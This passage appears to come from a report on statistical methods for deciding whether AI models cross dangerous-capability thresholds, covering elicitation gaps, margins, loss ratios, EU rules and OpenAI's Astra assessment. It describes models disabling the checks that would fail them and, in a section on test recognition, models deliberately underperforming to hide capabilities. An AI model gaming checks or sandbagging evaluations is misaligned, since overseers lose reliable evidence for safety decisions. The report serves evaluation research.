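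Cyber tasks resemble the top of the table more than the bottom. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau on two simulated networks. If success is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80%-success time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. A developer with a threshold of 8 hours would reach opposite verdicts at the two budgets. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a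 budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

Suppose the invented developer limited each run to 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 2 points to the invented model's score, an attacker who can use 40 million tokens per attempt, four doublings above the test's limit, gains 8 points, which accounts for the whole elicitation gap.

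The developer could measure this gap instead of guessing it. AISI's runs averaged about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 400 such runs would cost about $4,000, which is little compared with paying experts to write 40 tasks.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at small budgets because the model rarely succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but an attacker with one very valuable target may spend more. For a safety decision, it makes more sense to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea.

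Feedback also affects how often models succeed. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, success on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9 points if they didn't. Someone testing an exploit on their own copy of a program can see whether it works, so a test of that threat should give the model the same feedback.

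### Estimating the remaining gap

A developer can estimate part of the elicitation gap by comparing a basic setup with the best one it can build. It should tune the better setup on tasks it does not use for the final result, or the prompts may fit quirks of the test and exaggerate the gain. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. That would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score in the invented suite, so a developer with a small suite would do better to write or borrow separate tasks for tuning.

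The comparison shows how much the developer raised the score, but not how much further someone else could raise it. The pace of improvement gives some indication. If a first week of work on prompts and tools adds 6 points and a second week adds 1, a third is unlikely to add much. If the second week also adds 6, the developer has stopped too early. Even after gains level off, someone else may raise the score with a simple trick the team missed.

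Reading the records of failed runs can reveal problems that are easy to fix. The model may have refused a task, misread an instruction or lost access to a tool, or the provider may have served a compressed version of the model. If 12 of the 232 failed runs in the invented suite ended because a tool crashed, the crashes lowered the score by at most 12/400, or 3 percentage points. The developer should fix the tool and repeat those runs, which removes the bias, so there is no need to estimate it.

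How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attackers. AISI notes that they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' policies on whether elicitation matches what attackers could do. It gave one framework 75% for linking the two, but called for detail on the resources the developer assumed attackers had.

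Evaluators can also give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous skill. If these advantages are large enough, evaluators may draw out more capability than any attacker could, which would close the elicitation gap. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that this works only while the model's weights are secure, because anyone who stole them would have the same advantages.

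### Leaked tasks and tasks unlike the threat

Some biases raise the score. Contamination, where a model saw the test tasks or their solutions during training, may make it do better on them than on new tasks of the same kind. A model can also exploit flaws in the test, for example by finding the answer online or disabling the check that would have failed it. These errors cause false alarms, so they are less dangerous than an elicitation gap, but a developer that wants a pass can use them as an excuse to discard its most alarming results.

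Suppose the tasks in families A and B had been published before the invented model was trained. Dropping those families would lower the mean from 42% to 32%, with an upper bound of 46%, and the model would pass, though it may have done well on those tasks only because they are easy. The developer should write new versions of the tasks and compare the results. If the model succeeds 70% of the time on the new versions and 73% on the old, contamination added 3 points to two families out of eight, or less than 1 point to the mean. The developer could avoid most of this problem by keeping its tasks private.

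Tasks that differ from the real threat can bias the score in either direction. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The network was small and had no active defenses, and the model started with access to it, so its success rate against a well-defended company would probably be lower. But a real network may offer routes that the evaluators didn't think to include.

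Developers can estimate this bias directly by making a few tasks more realistic and seeing how the results change. AISI is adding active defenses to its simulated networks, which will allow such a comparison. Until a developer has made this comparison, it shouldn't lower a score on the grounds that real targets are harder. An assumed discount of 20 points would be larger than the sampling error for the whole invented suite.

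### Suites that a model has saturated

Models have saturated AISI's set of short cyber tasks as well as METR's suite. The AISI set includes six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit.

Saturation biases estimates downward, so a perfect score can't show whether a model has reached a threshold above the level of the hardest tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, which is shorter than the estimated horizon of 14 hours. Until harder tasks are ready, a developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a survey of staff who use the model.

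AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models from different years comparable. Both are good reasons to keep it for tracking a trend. But AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, so a developer shouldn't pass a model because of a horizon measured this way.

### Models that recognize a test

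A model may behave differently when something in a task suggests that it is being tested. In the worst case, it deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. The International Network recommends reporting how often models mention that they are being tested, and discussing how this might have affected the results. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure how often this happens.

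Evaluators can usually put a plausible size on the other biases, but deliberate underperformance could lower a score from 90% to 10% as easily as from 50% to 42%. A positive control doesn't rule it out, because it shows only that the procedure works on a different model. Training the model further on the tasks may restore the hidden performance where people can supply correct examples, but nobody can supply examples of attacks that haven't been discovered. If a developer has good reason to suspect deliberate underperformance, a low score is weak evidence for a pass, even after adding a few points to allow for it.

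### When tests lose sensitivity near the threshold

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how weak tests delay the discovery that a threshold has been crossed. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests at each level a sensitivity, r, for how readily they detect an AI system that has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects the danger. The paper assumes no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

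If the threshold is at level T and the AI system has reached level y, the chance that the evaluators have missed the crossing is

P(miss) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), integrated from T to y

If one suite has a sensitivity r of 2 at every level and another has 0.5, then once the system is well up the scale, their estimates are too low by an average of about 1/r, or half a level for the stronger suite and two levels for the weaker one. With a threshold at level 5 and danger rising by one level per time step, the stronger suite detects the crossing after about 0.5 steps on average and the weaker one after about 1.5. When the system reaches level 10, the probability that the weaker suite has still missed the crossing is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%.

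Now suppose that the evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests for the most dangerous abilities, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weaker suite, the chance of missing the crossing altogether becomes

exp( −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) ) = e^(−0.9) = 0.41

The stronger suite misses the crossing only 9% of the time, because it has a good chance of detecting the system between levels 5 and 6. When the weaker suite detects the crossing, the average delay is 1.27 steps. This is shorter than before only because many late detections have become misses.

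Placing the threshold where the tests are already weak is even worse. With a threshold at level 8, both suites would miss the crossing 82% of the time. Concentrating on the highest levels can delay detection. If sensitivity is low up to level 6 and high above it, the evaluators will probably still notice the crossing, but about one step later.

The integral starts at the threshold, so better tests below it don't reduce the chance of a miss, although they help evaluators see the danger approaching. Raising the weaker suite's sensitivity above level 6 from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower that chance from 41% to 27%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

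Their numbers are illustrative, not measured on real suites. The formula also assumes that detection at each level is independent. If one poor scaffold weakens every test, tests that miss a model at level 6 will probably miss it at level 7 too, so the real chance of a miss will be higher than the formula gives.

### Choosing a margin

A margin is an allowance for the bias that remains after the developer has fixed what it can. The developer adds it to the upper bound and passes the model only if the total is below the cut-off:

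score + allowance for sampling error + margin < cut-off

In the invented suite, the allowance for sampling error is 16 points. With a margin of 8 points, a model would have to score below about 26% to pass, assuming that families varied as much as they do now. With 80 families, the allowance would be between 4 and 5 points, and a score of 37% would pass. The margin is separate from the early-warning buffer, which allows for improvements in later models. A developer that needs both shouldn't count the same points toward both.

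The margin should be based on the high end of the gains measured on similar tasks. If better elicitation added 8 points on average but 15 for some models, a margin of 8 would be too small for those models.

Gains in percentage points also don't transfer well between easy and hard tasks. AISI gives the illustration of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% when its token budget grows from 2 million to 50 million. The gain is 25 points, but the odds of success increase eightfold. The same eightfold increase would raise the invented model's success rate from 42% to about 86%, and the rate in family H from 8% to about 41%. A developer that relies on a low success rate should therefore calculate the margin in odds as well as in points.

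### The dispute over margins

Critics can fairly call any margin arbitrary. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that protections must go beyond the capabilities a model has demonstrated, but that nobody can be certain how far. If the right margin is unknown, a developer under pressure can choose one small enough to permit a release, or a cautious reviewer can choose one so large that no model could pass, which makes testing pointless.

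But leaving the margin out means choosing a margin of zero, which is one of the few values that the evidence clearly contradicts for cyber tasks. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team, however skilled, can get everything out of a model that the internet will after its release, and that developers have to account for this when they set thresholds.

A margin is easier to justify in some areas than in others. On HealthBench, a much larger token budget made almost no difference, so a large margin for tokens there would mostly cause false alarms. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows for such differences. Developers of general-purpose AI who sign it accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a model that fails even the easiest tasks may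 not need months of elicitation.

As with the cut-off, the developer should write down the margin and the evidence for it before testing. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing, in which people under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and then try to justify the dismissal.

The developer can also publish the margin at which the verdict would change. If a model scored 25% on the invented suite, its upper bound would be about 41%, so it would pass only if the remaining bias were less than about 9 points. Readers who doubt the developer's margin can compare those 9 points with the gains other evaluators have measured, such as the 28-point difference between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7.

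## Set the cut-off by the cost of each mistake

The invented developer's model scored 42%, and there is about a 19% chance that its true success rate on attacks of this kind is above 50%. Whether 19% is low enough to pass the model depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a false alarm would delay a product by a month and a false pass could lead to a blackout, the developer should accept many false alarms to avoid one false pass.

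### The loss ratio

The loss ratio, L, is the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false alarm. With L = 10, releasing a dangerous model under weak safeguards is ten times as bad as putting strong safeguards on a harmless one.

Let P be the probability that the model has reached the capability threshold, and let one false alarm cost 1 unit. Passing the model costs L units if it is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, so the expected cost is P × L. Treating the model as over the threshold costs 1 unit if it is harmless, so the expected cost is 1 − P. The developer should treat the model as over the threshold when

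P × L > 1 − P, which is the same as P > 1 / (1 + L)

With L = 10, the line is 1/11, or 9.1%. The probability of crossing depends on which errors the developer counts.

| Error counted | Probability of crossing | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of safeguards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance between runs | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01 | About 1 | Pass |
| Choice of tasks | 8% | 0.80 | 0.92 | Pass |
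| Choice of families | 19% | 1.90 | 0.81 | Safeguards |

Only the family-level error triggers safeguards, and it is the right one to use because the threshold covers kinds of attack that the suite doesn't include.

The line changes with the loss ratio. The third column of the next table gives each line as a cut-off on the measured score, assuming that the spread between families stays the same and that all values of the mean were equally likely before the test.

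| L | Safeguards if P is above | Highest score that passes | Verdict on the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Pass |
| 4 | 20% | 42% | Pass, barely |
| 10 | 9.1% | 37% | Safeguards |
| 19 | 5% | 34% | Safeguards |
| 100 | 1% | 24% | Safeguards |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | Safeguards |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | None | Safeguards |

The developer originally planned to pass any model that scored below 50%. That plan corresponds to the first row of the table, where a false pass is no worse than a false alarm. The table also doesn't allow for bias. With an allowance for the 8-point elicitation gap, the probability of crossing would be about 50%, and any L above 1 would call for safeguards.

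The rule simplifies by treating every false pass as equally bad. A model with a true success rate of 51% is hardly more dangerous than one at 49%, and most of the 19% chance of a rate above 50% lies between 50% and 60%, with only 3.7% above 60%. A developer can account for this by using two costs, such as 4 units for a model between 50% and 60% and 40 units for one above 60%. The expected cost of passing is then about 0.15 × 4 + 0.037 × 40 = 2.1 units, still well above the 0.81 units for safeguards.

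### The same rule in odds

Kaur writes the rule in odds, P / (1 − P), and allows deployment only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. For the invented model, the odds are 0.19/0.81 = 0.23, more than twice the limit of 0.1.

To justify deployment from odds of O₀ before the test, the likelihood ratio of the result must be no higher than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

This gives a reason for choosing one standard of evidence over another when a test finds no harmful outputs. Suppose a regulator sets L at 100, the unsafe rate is 1%, and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. The number of prompts the developer must run without a harmful output then depends on how likely danger seemed before the test.

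| Chance of danger before the test | τ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0025 | 1,190 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 639 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 330 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 |

A developer that starts out 99% sure of safety needs only two prompts, and one that starts out slightly surer needs none. The arithmetic is correct, but it means a developer's confidence can replace the test.

The prior can also determine whether the invented model passes. With L = 10, the model would pass if the developer had expected a mean of about 30%, be very close to the cut-off for an expected mean of 40%, and need safeguards for an expected mean of 55%. A developer that uses this rule should base its prior on something outsiders can check, such as the previous model's score plus the usual gain between models.

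### Presuming that the model is dangerous

Developers can avoid choosing a prior by presuming that the model has crossed the threshold until test results rule that out. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, worked roughly this way. The company would keep its existing safeguards only if comprehensive testing showed that a model was "sufficiently below" the relevant thresholds. The quoted passages give no number for "sufficiently".

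The presumption matters most when there is little evidence. A developer that has run no tests but expects its model to be safe would pass the model under the loss-ratio rule, but would have to add safeguards under the presumption. The presumption also removes any advantage from testing too little, because fewer tasks give a wider interval, which makes it harder to pass.

But choosing a confidence level still implies a loss ratio. With a flat prior, requiring 95% confidence that the invented model is below 50% gives the same verdict as L = 19. Requiring 90% corresponds to L = 9, and 99% to L = 99. A developer that uses 95% for every threshold is implicitly treating a missed model as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether the model can help make a biological weapon or write good phishing emails.

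### Guard bands

Factory inspectors face the same problem when they measure a product that must not exceed some limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) explains their usual solution in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which reproduces the international document JCGM 106.

The guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to a product's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to its measured value. In the invented suite, the tolerance limit is 50% and the acceptance limit is the highest score that passes. The distance between the two limits is called a guard band.

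With no guard band, the limits are the same. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the producer and the customer share the consequences of wrong decisions.

A common guard band is two standard errors wide. If measurement errors are normally distributed, this keeps the chance that an accepted item is faulty at or below 2.3%. In the invented suite, two standard errors are 17 points, so a model would have to score below 33% to pass. With only eight families, a model scoring exactly 33% would still have a 4.3% chance of being above 50%. A 4.3% chance corresponds to a loss ratio of about 22, rather than the 43 that corresponds to 2.3%.

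The band can also be above the limit. Suppose the speed limit is 100 km/h and a police radar has a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver is speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at a measured 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers from false accusations but lets some speeders go. A developer that waits for clear proof of danger before adding safeguards makes the same trade-off, and may treat a dangerous model as safe.

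In OIML's example of a factory that makes precision resistors, about 10 in every 100 are faulty. The factory uses a narrow guard band, a quarter of the common width, and rejects 16 of every 100 resistors. These include 9 of the 10 faulty ones, but the other 7, or 44% of those rejected, are fine. The guide describes these false rejections as a trade-off for reducing the risk of accepting faulty products.

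The factory can calculate these figures because it has measured a large sample of its own output and knows how often it makes faulty resistors. AI developers have no comparable sample, so they can copy the guard band but can't use it to predict what share of their alarms will be false. The guide also assumes that inspectors have corrected every significant systematic error they know of, so a developer still needs a separate margin for bias.

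### Fixing the false-pass rate first

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed another approach in the 1930s. The developer first sets the highest acceptable chance of a false pass, such as 5%, then chooses the test with the fewest false alarms among those that meet this limit. Kaur's requirement of 299 clean prompts follows the same approach. If a model responds unsafely to 1% of prompts, the requirement keeps the chance of falsely certifying it below 5%.

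This needs no prior. The limit applies to the worst case, which is a model exactly at the threshold. The developer considers costs only when choosing the 5%.

But the guarantee can be misleading, because it limits the share of dangerous models that pass, while users of a released model may care more about the share of passed models that are dangerous. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) considers this second share, called the false omission rate, for language-model filters that block or keep an item whenever the result is uncertain.

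Suppose a test passes 5% of dangerous models and fails 20% of harmless ones. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, the test passes 0.5 dangerous and 72 harmless models on average, so 0.7% of passed models are dangerous. If 50 of the 100 are dangerous, 5.9% of passed models are dangerous, even though the false-pass rate is still 5%.

A fixed 5% limit on false passes can also waste good data. Suppose a developer makes 300 independent runs to tell a dangerous success rate of 10% from an acceptable rate of 2%. The 5% limit lets it pass a model with up to 21 successes, even though 21 successes are more than 20,000 times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 2%. With L = 10 and even odds beforehand, the loss-ratio rule would allow at most 13 successes. That lowers the chance of a false pass from about 5% to under 0.1%, while models with the acceptable rate still fail less than 1% of the time.

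This example assumes that the true rate is either 10% or 2%. If it could be 7%, a model with 21 successes might well be below the limit, so passing it would be more reasonable.

### Where the four rules agree

For the invented suite, the four rules give similar cut-offs.

| Rule | Setting | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | L = 10, flat prior | 37% |
| Presumption of danger | 95% confidence | 34% |
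| Guard band | Two standard errors | 33% |
| Neyman-Pearson | At most 5% false passes | 34% |

The four rules agree because each sets the cut-off between 1.5 and 2 standard errors below 50%. A model that scored 42% does not pass under any of them. With 80 families and the same spread, a model that scored 44% would pass under all four.

The rules can disagree when the developer has a strong prior, because only the loss-ratio rule uses one. With an expected mean of 30%, the loss-ratio rule would pass the invented model and the other three wouldn't. The loss-ratio rule also adjusts when the stakes change. If the developer learned that a power company used the software targeted in its tasks, L would go up and the cut-off would fall. Under the other rules, someone would have to change the confidence level to move the cut-off.

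A developer could use the loss ratio to choose the confidence level and then apply the presumption of danger with no prior. The cut-off would still depend on how bad each mistake is, and an optimistic prior couldn't cause the model to pass. But this method ignores good evidence from earlier models, so it causes more false alarms.

### The margins that the EU's Code requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but doesn't say how large it must be. The Future of Life Institute publishes a copy online. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission says developers can rely on this chapter to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models.

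Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers must include a margin that is "appropriate" and takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model after the assessment
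- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that may not work, for example because users get around them.

The second item, taking past accuracy into account, would require a developer to check how often it had underestimated the capabilities of earlier models and to widen its margin if it had done so regularly.

A developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so it bears the burden of proof, as it does under the presumption of danger. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but there it says only that developers should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For the invented suite, a developer could call a margin of either 2 or 20 points appropriate, and the verdict on the model could depend on that choice.

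Developers must defend their choice in a report to the EU's AI Office before release. The report must detail the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

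### When to test more

The developer can also postpone the verdict and collect more evidence. Suppose it could spend three weeks testing the model on new task families. The new test would wrongly pass 5% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 20% of harmless ones. L is 10, the next scheduled assessment is ten weeks away, and costs build up evenly until then.

If the developer acts on the new test's result, the expected cost over a full ten weeks is

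0.19 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.81 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.26

But the result takes three weeks to arrive, so this applies to the remaining seven. The cost of the first three weeks depends on whether the developer uses safeguards while it waits.

| Choice | Expected cost over ten weeks |
|---|---|
| Pass the model now | 1.90 |
| Use safeguards for all ten weeks | 0.81 |
| Test for three weeks without safeguards, then act on the result | 0.75 |
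| Test for three weeks with safeguards, then act on the result | 0.42 |

Testing with provisional safeguards costs about half as much as keeping the safeguards for the whole period. The difference, 0.39 units, is the most the developer should pay for the test. If a false alarm would cost the developer $20 million, the test is worth up to about $8 million.

Without safeguards during the wait, nearly all of the benefit disappears. Even that comparison could understate the harm from a false pass, because the harm may not build up evenly. Someone who steals the model's weights in the first week has them permanently, whereas the developer can lift a safeguard at any time. Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must likewise restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again before proceeding. OpenAI similarly continued smaller-scale work on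 Astra under stricter controls while it gathered more evidence.

More testing isn't always worthwhile. A reassuring result from the new test would lower the probability of danger from 19% to 1.4%. That is low enough to go without safeguards at L = 10, but at L = 100 the cut-off is 1%, so the model would need safeguards whatever the test found. In that case, the developer should look for a more accurate test or keep the safeguards. Repeating the old tasks wouldn't help much either, since more runs would hardly change the 19%.

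A better test can make both mistakes less likely at once, which moving the cut-off cannot do. In one of OIML's examples, making measurements five times as precise reduces the chance of accepting a faulty item from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the chance of rejecting a good one from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

Laboratories often save money by screening first and confirming later. In OIML's example, a laboratory screens farm animals for a banned steroid that also occurs naturally. The legal limit is 2.00 micrograms per liter, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, when it is 95% sure that the sample exceeds the limit. A developer should instead set its screening line below the limit, since a dangerous model that gets through screening won't get a second test. The developer should also schedule the second test in advance and keep the safeguards if the result is still unclear.

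### Nobody knows L

The obvious objection to the loss ratio is that nobody can reliably quantify the harm from a cyberattack that hasn't happened. The harm includes deaths, financial losses and lost public trust, and experts would disagree about the size of each.

Fortunately, the developer doesn't need an exact figure. It can calculate the loss ratio at which the verdict would change:

L = (1 − P) / P = 0.81 / 0.19 = 4.3

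The verdict then depends on whether a false pass is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts this ratio, L, at 20 would reach the same verdict as someone who puts it at 2,000. If P were 1%, the verdict would change at L = 99, and their disagreement would matter.

Even a crude estimate can narrow the range. Suppose a false alarm would cost $50 million in delays and lost business, and a false pass would add a 2% chance of an attack causing $100 billion in damage. The expected cost of a false pass is then $2 billion, so L is 40. If the added chance were 0.2%, L would be 4, and the invented model would narrowly pass. The developer could therefore concentrate on estimating that chance.

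The estimate of L also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI companies now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If a rival has already released a similar model, a false pass might add only a quarter as much harm. L would fall from 10 to 2.5, the cut-off would rise to 29%, and the model in the example would pass. The next company could then make the same argument by pointing to both models. The paper warns of this "boiling frog" effect, in which shifting baselines let total risk grow unnoticed. A developer can guard against it by also calculating L against a fixed baseline, such as a world without these models.

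### When the worst case swamps everything

If a false pass could kill millions of people, L might be a million or more. The cut-off would then be below one in a million, and no set of tasks could show that a model was that safe. Every model would fail, so critics can reasonably ask what the point of testing is.

L should reflect the expected harm from a false pass, not the harm from the worst outcome. A dangerous model released by mistake usually wouldn't cause a catastrophe, because someone would have to want to misuse it, succeed at every other step and get past other defenses. If the chance of a catastrophe were one in 10,000, one that was a million times as bad as a false alarm would add only 100 to L.

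That chance is a guess, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to guess low. But a very high L leads to a reasonable policy for thresholds of this kind, because treating a model as over the threshold usually means adding safeguards, not abandoning the model. If the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, the developer should add them without waiting for proof of danger. Task results would then matter mainly when a developer wants to do without the safeguards, and it would also need other kinds of evidence, as Kaur argues for very rare harms.

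This works only if the safeguards can withstand a determined attacker. If they can't, calling the model dangerous and releasing it anyway does little to prevent a catastrophe.

### False alarms also do damage

Strong safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, including network defenders. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it expected the safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend" at first. It warned that they might stop long-running agent tasks or tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that Astra was dangerous, but a false alarm would cause the same disruption for no benefit. If defenders can't use a model to find a flaw, an attacker with another model may find it first.

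The loss ratio already includes these harms, which make a false alarm worse and so reduce L. If counting the harm to defenders tripled the loss from a false alarm, L would fall from 10 to 3.3, the cut-off would rise to 23%, and the invented model would pass. A developer that counts only its own delays will therefore set the cut-off too low.

A developer can reduce the conflict by using a different loss ratio for each safeguard. Protecting the weights from theft hardly affects users, so L might be 50, which puts the cut-off at 2%. Blocking advanced security work affects defenders directly, so L might be 5, which puts the cut-off at 17%. At a 19% probability, the developer would do both. At 9%, it would only protect the weights. OpenAI used a related idea when it first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned a program for defenders later.

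The calculation works less well for the loss of trust. At L = 10, a developer acts even when the probability that the model is harmless is 10 in 11. After several false alarms in a row, staff and customers may start to ignore alarms, including a real one. The harm from each false alarm therefore depends on how many came before it, which a rule for a single decision leaves out.

A company may keep more of its credibility after a false alarm if its announcement stated the uncertainty. It could say that there is a 19% chance the model has reached the threshold and that it is acting as a precaution. That statement would not be wrong if later tests showed the model was below the threshold, whereas a statement that the model "has reached" it would be. Weather forecasters similarly don't lose their credibility when they give a 19% chance of rain and it stays dry.

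### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

*The Threshold Problem* (Freese, 2026) argues that numbers make a political decision look technical. Someone has to decide how much risk other people must live with, and that person may have billions invested in going ahead.

The loss ratio shows how much this conflict of interest can matter. Suppose that after a false alarm the developer loses 1 unit and its customers lose another 1, while after a false pass the developer loses 2 units through lawsuits and lost business and everyone else loses 38. The developer's loss ratio is 2, which gives a line of 33%, so the invented model passes. For society as a whole, the ratio is 40/2 = 20, which gives a line of 4.8%, so the model needs safeguards. The developer could reach the wrong verdict without any statistical error or bad faith.

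OIML treats the balance between the two risks in factories as "a business or policy decision". That is acceptable when the customer knows about the risk, has agreed to the rule and can buy from someone else. People who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack haven't agreed to any such rule. Yet the chief executive and another company officer made the final determination under the earlier Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and informed the board and a trust before going ahead.

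The EU's rules, too, give developers "considerable discretion" over how to evaluate and report biological risks, which makes results hard to compare, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that some of these choices are hidden in the methods. For example, OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes makes false passes less likely and false alarms more likely. Martino Lena considers the practice defensible but objects that OpenAI's report doesn't identify it as a choice about which error to prefer.

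Hidden choices also make it hard to know how cautious a decision is overall. A developer might count refusals as successes, assume a pessimistic prior, add a margin for bias and then set L at 100. Each step is reasonable, but together they could make almost any model fail. Another developer could cite L = 100 as evidence of caution even though its optimistic prior cancels most of the effect.

Having a regulator set L would take the decision away from people who profit from a release, but the regulator may set L too high, because voters can see a disaster it failed to prevent more easily than the benefits of a model it delayed. There is also no neutral value of L. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in discussing which AI companies should undergo audits, points out that people differ in how willing they are to accept unnecessary audits or missed dangers.

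Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology moves so fast. She proposes that the regulator own a public list of the points at which developers have to make value judgments. Developers would still make those judgments themselves, but they would report each decision and the principles behind it. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers.

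For pass/fail decisions, such a list would be most useful if it required numbers. A regulator can dispute L = 3, a prior mean of 30% and no margin for bias, whereas a statement that a company "prioritizes safety" doesn't distinguish it from any other company. Kaur's reporting template already includes the loss ratio and the prior odds. Kaur also recommends independent evaluation, because better methods can't remove the conflict of interest. An outside evaluator could estimate the 19% without any say over L, and whoever set L could do so before the evaluator reported the result.

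## How developers and reviewers have made the call

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each publicly explained how they decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. None of them justified the decisions below with a loss ratio, and they reported most of the key results without an interval. The evidence also varied in quality. OpenAI had successful attacks, Google DeepMind had a set of failed attacks, and Anthropic at one point relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

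### OpenAI's Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. It then ran more benchmarks and had experts test the model. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. However, the Critical level concerns undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI was also worried that the model might have seen material about the known flaws during training.

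OpenAI therefore built a replacement benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is closer to what the threshold describes.

Twenty flaws are a small sample. If a model exploited half of them, the 95% interval would extend about 22 percentage points each way, even if the flaws were unrelated. All twenty are in one program, so they resemble a single task family, and the result provides little evidence about other software.

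The expert tests filled part of that gap. In them, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These successes matter more than the 100%, because one reproducible success is nearly enough to show that a model has the ability.

OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra could do this in "many" hardened systems. The published examples come from browsers and one operating system. These are among the most heavily defended software, so Astra could probably also break into less protected systems. But OpenAI didn't say how many systems it would take to count as "many".

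The trade publication R&D World noted that the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol relies on an unpublished internal benchmark, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. It added that Astra had the access OpenAI gives to its Daybreak Blue program for defenders, not the default. That was the right choice for a capability test, since ordinary safeguards would have lowered the score.

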